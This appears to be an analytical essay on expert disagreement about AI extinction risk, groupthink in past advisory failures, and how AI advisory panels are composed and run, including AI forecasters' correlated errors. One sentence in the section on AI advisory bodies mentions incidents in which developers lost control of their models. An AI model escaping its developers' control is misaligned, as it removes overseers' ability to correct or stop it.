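Forecasters' differences over how fast AI will progress explain only part of their disagreement about risk. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. Superforecasters raised their median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The experts' estimate was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

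The panel's newer figures support the same conclusion. If two people accept the experts' risk estimates of 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid, and ignore anything in between, then one who gives rapid progress a 10% chance would put the overall risk at 2.8%. One who gives it a 50% chance would put the risk at 6%, about twice as high. The concerned group in the adversarial collaboration put the risk at more than 160 times the sceptics' figure, so most of that gap must come from beliefs about what powerful AI would do and how well people would respond.

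Time will settle this disagreement only slowly, and if the catastrophe happens, there may be no survivors to score the forecasts. The sceptics gave a 99.88% probability that it would not happen by 2100, and the concerned group gave 80%. Those probabilities differ by a factor of only 1.25, so if 2100 passes without a catastrophe, an observer who had considered the two groups equally credible would favour the sceptics by just 56% to 44%.

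Smaller events can provide earlier evidence. The panel's experts gave even odds that a major AI-driven harm event, if one happens by 2050, will happen by 2035. The next large group of questions from the 2022 tournament comes due in 2030. On one of them, superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and experts 9%, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The answers will help show who understands AI better, but the adversarial collaboration suggests that they will not change many estimates of extinction risk.

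### Homogeneity and three rival explanations

The AI risk community mostly did better than outsiders on the AI progress questions with known answers, which is evidence against the idea that a shared outlook made its members worse at forecasting. Their shared belief that AI would improve quickly happened to be closer to the truth than the doubts of superforecasters, the public and most AI researchers. Homogeneity may still have inflated their estimates of catastrophe, and some evidence for this is that they overestimated other people's concern. But the gap between experts and superforecasters has other plausible causes.

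Superforecasters learn to start from base rates, or how often similar events have happened. Humanity has never gone extinct, and earlier predictions of human-level AI did not come true, so this habit leads to low estimates of both extinction risk and AI progress. It also explains why superforecasters expected less than experts did from both AI and climate technology, and were more accurate only on climate technology. The habit works well in most fields, as the success of the simple rules in the tournament suggests. It fails when something unprecedented happens, and a politically balanced group of superforecasters would fail in the same way because they would use the same method.

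Selection is harder to separate from homogeneity. People who already consider AI dangerous are more likely to study it for a living, so the field would be worried even if its members never spoke to one another. In the tournament, participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease. Knowing more about AI would not explain this pattern, but a general tendency to worry might. If selection is the cause, encouraging more debate inside the field would do little, and organisers would need to recruit people who have studied AI closely but weren't already alarmed by it when they started.

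Better information may also explain some of the experts' pessimism. People who followed AI closely in 2022 had reasons to expect rapid progress that generalists might not have known about. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who took part in the tournament, thought that many of his colleagues had dismissed recent advances as the usual hype, and he could not get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. On the panel, however, employees of AI companies and other industry experts did not forecast systematically faster progress than economists, which suggests that inside knowledge did not make a large difference. Knowing how to build AI also gives people little expertise in how governments would react to a dangerous system, or in how hard it would be to kill people in remote places, which superforecasters cited as a reason for doubting extinction.

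Researchers could separate these explanations by comparing people who know the same amount about AI but differ in their ties to the community. If experts who had never attended an effective altruism meetup were as worried as those who had, homogeneity would be a poor explanation. Surveying people before they enter the field and again a few years later would help show whether they were already worried when they arrived (selection) or became more worried afterwards (influence).

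## How advisory panels fail and how they can be composed

Governments have to pick their advisers on AI now, before anyone has done that research, with past failures as the usual guide. Three official inquiries, held after the 2008 financial crisis, the invasion of Iraq and the Covid-19 pandemic, concluded that advisers had thought too much alike. None blamed the advisers' party politics, and the quality of their evidence that uniform thinking caused the failures varies a lot.

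### Three inquiries

The International Monetary Fund is supposed to warn its member countries about economic dangers. In 2011 its own Independent Evaluation Office reported that from 2004 to 2007 the fund had been overconfident about large financial institutions and played down the risks of housing booms and new financial products.

The IMF Independent Evaluation Office put much of the blame on intellectual uniformity. The staff were a close-knit group of macroeconomists who believed that markets would discipline the banks and that crises were unlikely in advanced economies. They ignored or misread figures they already had on credit growth and household finances, so missing data was not the main problem. The IMF also discouraged dissent. Several senior staff said that voicing strong contrarian views could "ruin one's career".

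Most of this evidence comes from interviews and surveys after the crash, and the evaluators acknowledge that they used subjective judgement to weigh the causes. In their formal reply, the staff of the IMF (2011) said they had mentioned many of the vulnerabilities in Britain and the United States but misjudged how much these mattered to the whole system. The evaluation's comparison with emerging markets also weakens its own explanation. IMF economists did raise the alarm about some of these markets, where they had less data. They may have done so because their theory implied that only rich countries were safe. But they also felt freer to criticise small countries than the governments that own most of the fund, which is a reason unrelated to thinking alike.

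The failure on Iraq was a false alarm. In a joint estimate of October 2002, the American intelligence agencies said that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme (Kerr 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Inspectors later found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee blamed a "collective presumption" across the agencies, according to conclusions reprinted by OnTheIssues. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Iraq 'Failures' Condemned* reported that analysts treated ambiguous satellite photos as compelling evidence and discarded information that did not fit.

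The Senate committee had better evidence than the IMF's evaluators because it could compare the estimate with the raw intelligence behind it. It found that the intelligence did not support most of the main judgements. This establishes the error, but not that group dynamics caused it. PBS (2004) reported that the committee's chairman, Pat Roberts, called it "a global intelligence failure", which suggests that consulting allied agencies would not have helped much. It is also unclear whether a politically mixed team of analysts would have done better. Of the 50 Democratic senators, 29 voted to authorise the war, although that vote is only a rough sign of what a senator believed about the weapons.

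*Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024), the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, found that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Officials had planned for influenza and assumed that the same plan would work for anything else. They also wrongly believed that the country was well prepared, and they had not worked out in advance how effective measures such as lockdowns would be. Public Health England had planned for outbreaks of a few hundred cases.

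The uniformity was partly disciplinary, since nearly all the advice came from biomedical scientists and very little from economists or social scientists. It was also institutional, because the expert committees mostly answered questions that the health department set. Andrew Pollard, who chaired the vaccination committee, said that as far as he knew the department had never asked it to plan for any pandemic except influenza. Experts with different politics would probably have left the same gap given the same questions.

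Hallett's evidence for groupthink is mostly testimony. Nine people and one professional institute blamed groupthink for the lack of preparedness, and two witnesses disagreed. Those who blamed it included David Cameron, George Osborne and Jeremy Hunt, who had all held high office during the years of poor preparation. That explanation suits former ministers because it spreads the responsibility. Outsiders also overrated the UK's preparedness. An international index ranked the country second in the world for health security in 2019.

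### Groupthink

The psychologist Irving Janis popularized the term *groupthink* in a 1972 book about American foreign policy disasters, including the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba. He argued that members of a close-knit group can come to care more about agreeing than about judging their options realistically. Similar backgrounds and ideology were only one of several contributing causes he listed, along with isolation from outsiders, stress, and a leader who reveals a preference early.

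Experiments have given Janis's theory of groupthink weak support, especially for the role of cohesion, which he considered central. In 1977 the psychologist Matie Flowers had groups discuss an imaginary crisis. Groups whose leader encouraged open discussion proposed more solutions and used more of the available facts than groups whose leader pushed a preferred answer. Whether the members already knew each other made no difference. In 1992 Tetlock and colleagues rated historical accounts of Janis's cases and similarly found that groupthink was associated with faulty procedures, but not with cohesion or stress. Few experiments, if any, have tested the role of ideology in Janis's full theory.

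Janis compared failures with successes. His best-known success was the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which President Kennedy handled with many of the same advisers who had approved the Bay of Pigs plan 18 months earlier. Kennedy had changed the procedure. He sometimes left the room so that people would speak freely, and he brought in outside experts. This comparison may show that a group can improve without changing its members. But Janis chose the cases and knew how each had ended, so he may have seen groupthink more readily in the disasters.

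Inquiries have a worse problem, because they examine only failures. Suppose 80 of 100 panels are like-minded and 20 are mixed, and one in ten of each kind fails badly. Eight of the ten failures will involve like-minded panels, so investigators will keep finding uniform thinking even though it made no difference. Even if mixed panels failed twice as often, eight of the 12 failures would still involve like-minded ones. Learning whether composition matters is beyond any inquiry's remit, because it requires sampling panels regardless of outcome, having people who don't know the outcomes rate how varied each panel was, and then comparing failure rates.

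### Balance rules in American law

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 already requires the membership of committees that advise the US government to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and with regard to the committee's work (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2024). The Act does not specify which points of view count, and judges have struggled to apply it. In 1989 a consumer group complained that a food safety committee had no consumer advocates. The group lost, and the three appeal judges wrote three different opinions, one of which held that courts had no usable standard for deciding such cases.

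A dispute over vaccines has since given the rule more force. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that recommends vaccines to Americans, calling it a rubber stamp. Medical organisations sued over the replacements. In January 2026 Judge Brian Murphy found it plausible that the new committee was unfairly balanced toward vaccine sceptics, according to Fierce Pharma's *Judge allows providers' lawsuit against RFK Jr.'s ACIP changes to move forward*. AAI's *Federal Court Blocks U.S. Vaccine Policy Overhaul* (2026) reports that in March he suspended 13 appointments and every vote the new committee had taken. The government appealed. In June its lawyers asked for a faster hearing, complaining in Woodward and Zorn's (2026) *Motion to Expedite Appeal and for Expedited Briefing Schedule* that one judge had "frozen the architecture" of the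 immunisation system.

Both sides in this dispute could say they wanted balance, since Kennedy's supporters thought the old committee too uniformly in favour of vaccines and his opponents thought the new one too uniformly against them. The judge had firmer grounds in procedure and qualifications, which a court can check much more easily than it can decide how many sceptics a committee should have. BioSpace's *Kennedy’s Vaccine Policy Overhaul Stymied by Federal Judge* quotes him as writing that Kennedy had skipped the "rigorous screening" of earlier appointments. The court also found that only about six of 15 members had meaningful expertise in vaccines, according to Your Local Epidemiologist's *A win for your access to vaccines, federal accountability, and health*.

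The National Academies, which carry out many scientific studies for the US government, have a more detailed policy that distinguishes conflicts of interest from bias. A financial stake in the outcome normally disqualifies a candidate, but a strong opinion does not, and the Academies try to offset it with members who think differently. They publish the names of proposed members for comment, and the members discuss their own biases at the first meeting. The policy covers opinions about the subject but not party affiliation. An Academies committee argued in 2004 that a scientist's voting record was as irrelevant to an appointment as height or hair colour. The House of Representatives passed a bill in 2016 that would have required agencies to choose advisers without regard to party, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2016), but it went no further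 that year.

### Who advises on AI

Three international bodies now assess AI for governments. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel whose annual reports cover AI's opportunities as well as its risks. The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of a 2023 summit in Britain. It reviews research on the most advanced systems under rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The EU's panel helps enforce the AI Act, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) governs its membership.

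| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | 40 members | Over 30 writers, senior advisers and a panel from over 30 countries and organisations | Up to 60 members |
| Who chooses them | Secretary-General recommends, General Assembly appoints | Chair picks writers and senior advisers, governments and organisations nominate the panel | European Commission |
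| Expertise | AI and related fields, several disciplines | Range of backgrounds and fields | Technical, scientific and social, including fundamental rights |
| Nationality | At most two per country, with regional balance | Nominees from each participating country | One to three per member state where possible, and at least four-fifths from the EU and its close partners |
| Gender | Balance | No rule | Balance where possible |
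| Ties to AI companies | Members disclose them | Contributors disclose them | Members may not work for AI providers |
| Political ideology | No rule | No rule | No rule |
| Views on AI risk | No rule | "Breadth of views", undefined | No rule |

None of the three considers ideology, and only the rules for the safety report mention views. Those rules don't specify which views, or how many people should hold each. Requiring several disciplines is a poor substitute for requiring different views. On the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, economists, computer scientists and people from AI companies gave similar forecasts, and most of the disagreement was within each profession. A body could therefore satisfy every rule in the table even if its members all put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, or all at 0.1%.

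In practice, the safety report's senior advisers disagree about risk. For the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned that AI could cause human extinction, and Arvind Narayanan, who argues that AI is a normal technology whose effects will arrive gradually. This variety depended on the chair, Yoshua Bengio, who is well known for warning about catastrophic risks. The 2024 rules gave him the final say on who wrote the report and what it said.

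The three bodies also share people. Bengio chairs the safety report and, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*, co-chairs the UN panel. He is also on the European Commission's membership list for the EU panel. Ten of the EU panel's 60 members took part in the 2026 safety report, four as chair, writers or senior advisers and six as informal reviewers. Overlap is hard to avoid in a young field, but a minister who hears the same warning from all three bodies should count it as fewer than three independent opinions.

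Objections to the UN panel's membership have mostly concerned governments, not opinions about AI. According to the United Nations, when the General Assembly voted on the panel, Ukraine objected to Russia's nominee, citing links to a state-owned bank, while Mexico praised the panel's "solid balance" of disciplines and regions. The Inquirer reported that an American delegate complained about the "nontransparent way" the organisers had chosen the members.

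Variety matters more under some voting rules than others. The EU panel can formally alert regulators to a dangerous model only if more than half its members agree, so 30 sceptics out of 60 could block a correct warning. But a request for information from an AI company needs the support of only a third, so a worried minority of 20 could gather evidence. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. How members divided over those incidents would be better evidence of the range of views on the panel than their nationalities are.

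### Procedures that bring out disagreement

A panel can change how it works more easily than who belongs to it. The easiest change is for members to write down their estimates and reasons before anyone speaks. Suppose the errors of 12 panellists have a correlation of 0.2 when they answer privately, but 0.6 when they first hear what the chair thinks. The panel is then equivalent to 3.8 independent forecasters in the first case and 1.6 in the second, by the formula for the effective number of forecasters.

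There is fairly good evidence for collecting private estimates. The Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s, collects anonymous estimates, shows everyone a summary and lets them revise. In a 1999 review, Gene Rowe and George Wright counted 12 studies in which Delphi groups did better than a plain average of first estimates and two in which they did worse. Delphi groups also did better than ordinary discussion groups in five studies and worse in one. Many of these studies used students and almanac questions, and private estimates cannot remove a bias that every member shares, but they do let the chair see whether members disagreed before the discussion.

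Publishing dissents preserves disagreement that a consensus report would leave out. The safety report's 2024 rules allow panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft to have their views noted in a footnote or appendix. There is little evidence that publishing dissents improves decisions. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, doubting that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The public version did not name the agencies that disagreed, and the dissent did not change the policy. A recorded dissent helps only if the decision-maker reads it and wants to know why the experts differ.

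Hallett thinks ministers should ask for that. William Hague, as foreign secretary, told officials to inform him whenever they disagreed. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, objected that a minister cannot choose between competing scientific views "in the heat of an emergency". Hallett proposes having the argument earlier, while there is time to test each option. That is sensible for a pandemic plan, but it will be harder with AI if an unexpected incident forces a decision within days.

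Hallett also recommends red teams, groups of outsiders who look for flaws in a plan. Outsiders are less likely to share the plan's assumptions and needn't worry about annoying a colleague. But she based this on witnesses' opinions, not on a comparison of plans with and without red teams. The American intelligence agencies had such procedures before the Iraq war and didn't use them. Some British "challenge groups" had little say over what they examined. And if authentic dissent works better than an assigned devil's advocate, as the laboratory experiments suggest, a red team whose members privately agree with the plan may miss its main weakness. An AI panel would do better to recruit people who already think the plan is wrong.

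When panel members disagree deeply, an adversarial collaboration can help them find out why. The 2024 project on AI risk did not bring the two sides much closer, but it showed that they differed far less about the next thousand years than about this century. This is useful to a minister because it changes which policies are worth arguing about. Such a project takes many hours, though, and someone has to invite both sides first.

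Strong evidence supports using scored track records on short-range questions, where good forecasters tend to stay good. Scoring also gives no ideology an advantage, at least if the questions are fair. But it takes many questions to tell two advisers apart. Suppose one adviser's true Brier score is 0.15 and another's is 0.20, and the gap between them varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.25. The difference would reach twice its standard error after about 100 questions (0.25/√100 = 0.025), and few advisers have ever answered that many. Organisers can learn faster about a whole group, as the correction for political scientists' pessimism shows, but a group's accuracy on next year's events may be a poor guide to its accuracy on catastrophes decades away.

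### Political quotas

Procedures cannot bring out an objection that no member would think of making. The most direct remedy is to reserve seats for people with different politics. No one has run an experiment comparing expert panels with and without political quotas, so the case for reserving seats rests on the indirect evidence from groups and teams.

The best-known objection is false balance. If nearly all the evidence supports one side, giving the other side half the seats misrepresents the science and may make the panel's average less accurate. This is a strong argument against equal numbers but a weaker one against reserving one or two of 12 seats, because a single dissenter can provide most of the error-checking benefit. A panel could also let dissenters publish objections without giving them enough votes to block a conclusion.

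Quotas may also lower a panel's expertise when one side has few experts to choose from. Suppose a field has 500 experts, 30 of them conservatives, and skill is unrelated to politics. A 12-member panel that reserves three seats for conservatives takes the top 10% of the conservatives (three of 30) and the top 2% of the others (nine of 470). If skill follows a bell curve, the three conservatives will be about 0.7 standard deviations less skilled on average than the other nine members. This loss of skill could outweigh the benefit of a mixed panel on questions where both sides make much the same errors, but the mixed panel could still be more accurate on a politically charged question where their errors differ a lot. The loss is also smaller if organisers can recruit from neighbouring fields.

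National quotas on AI panels raise the same worry. In *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* (Zenner 2025), a European Parliament adviser doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus would each have an expert ready to judge the most advanced systems, and wanted the Commission to choose the best people regardless of nationality. The regulation allows exceptions when no suitable candidate applies or when the quota would leave gaps in expertise. Tech Policy Press similarly warned that the UN's limit of two members per nationality could exclude first-rate researchers. Governments accept this possible loss of expertise for the sake of legitimacy, but evidently not for the sake of variety in political outlook or in views on AI risk.

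Patronage is another risk, because whoever fills the reserved seats may choose loyalists, or opponents who rarely object. American regulatory commissions offer some evidence, since the law often limits how many commissioners may belong to one party. Brian Feinstein and Daniel Hemel, in *Partisan Balance with Bite* (2018), found that in recent decades the members from the opposing party have differed ideologically from the president's appointees. So quotas can deliver genuine opponents, though this doesn't show that quotas lead to better decisions. The Federal Election Commission, with three seats for each party, has often deadlocked. A quota also doesn't protect members whom the government can dismiss, as Donald Trump showed in 2025 by firing both Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission.

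A party quota seems a bad fit for AI panels, because left and right have no settled positions on how dangerous AI is and an international panel has no common set of parties. It would make more sense to ask every candidate for a few probabilities before appointment, such as the chance of a major AI-caused disaster by 2035, and to publish the spread of answers without names. Candidates could exaggerate to win a place as a sceptic or a worrier, so organisers should compare the answers with the candidates' earlier writing. A panel chosen this way would have diverse views on the question it has to answer, which is the kind of diversity the experiments on dissent tested.

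### AI systems as an outside voice

AI forecasters could give a panel an opinion from outside its social circle. They cost little, don't depend on colleagues' approval and can read far more than any member. In Bright Line Watch's 2026 comparison, AI systems identified evidence that human forecasters had overlooked.

Consulting several language models may add less than it seems to. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues examined more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong answers to a four-option question would agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had made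 them, so the problem could get worse as models improve.

The 60% figure is not a correlation, so it can't be used in the formula for the effective number of forecasters. But if the errors of three AI forecasters did have a correlation of 0.6, the three would be worth only 1.4 independent ones. The study also used exam questions, which differ from forecasts, and its models are now old. Variety among AI systems can still help, since Litvak's AI reviewers, looking for planted errors in psychology papers, caught many more together than any of them did alone.

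An AI's value to a panel depends mostly on whether its errors differ from the members' errors. Three AI systems that all make the same mistake can still improve the panel's average if the human members tend to make the opposite one, provided the panel counts the three systems as a single estimate. But the models were trained on text that includes the experts' own papers, so they may have picked up the same assumptions.

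The EU bars its panel members from working for AI providers, but the strongest forecasting systems run on those providers' models. If a panel uses these systems on questions about AI, the forecasts might influence how governments regulate the companies that built the models. Using models from several companies only partly solves this conflict of interest, because the companies share some interests. A panel could record the AI forecasts alongside its members' private estimates, then check whether the two miss in the same direction as the outcomes become known.
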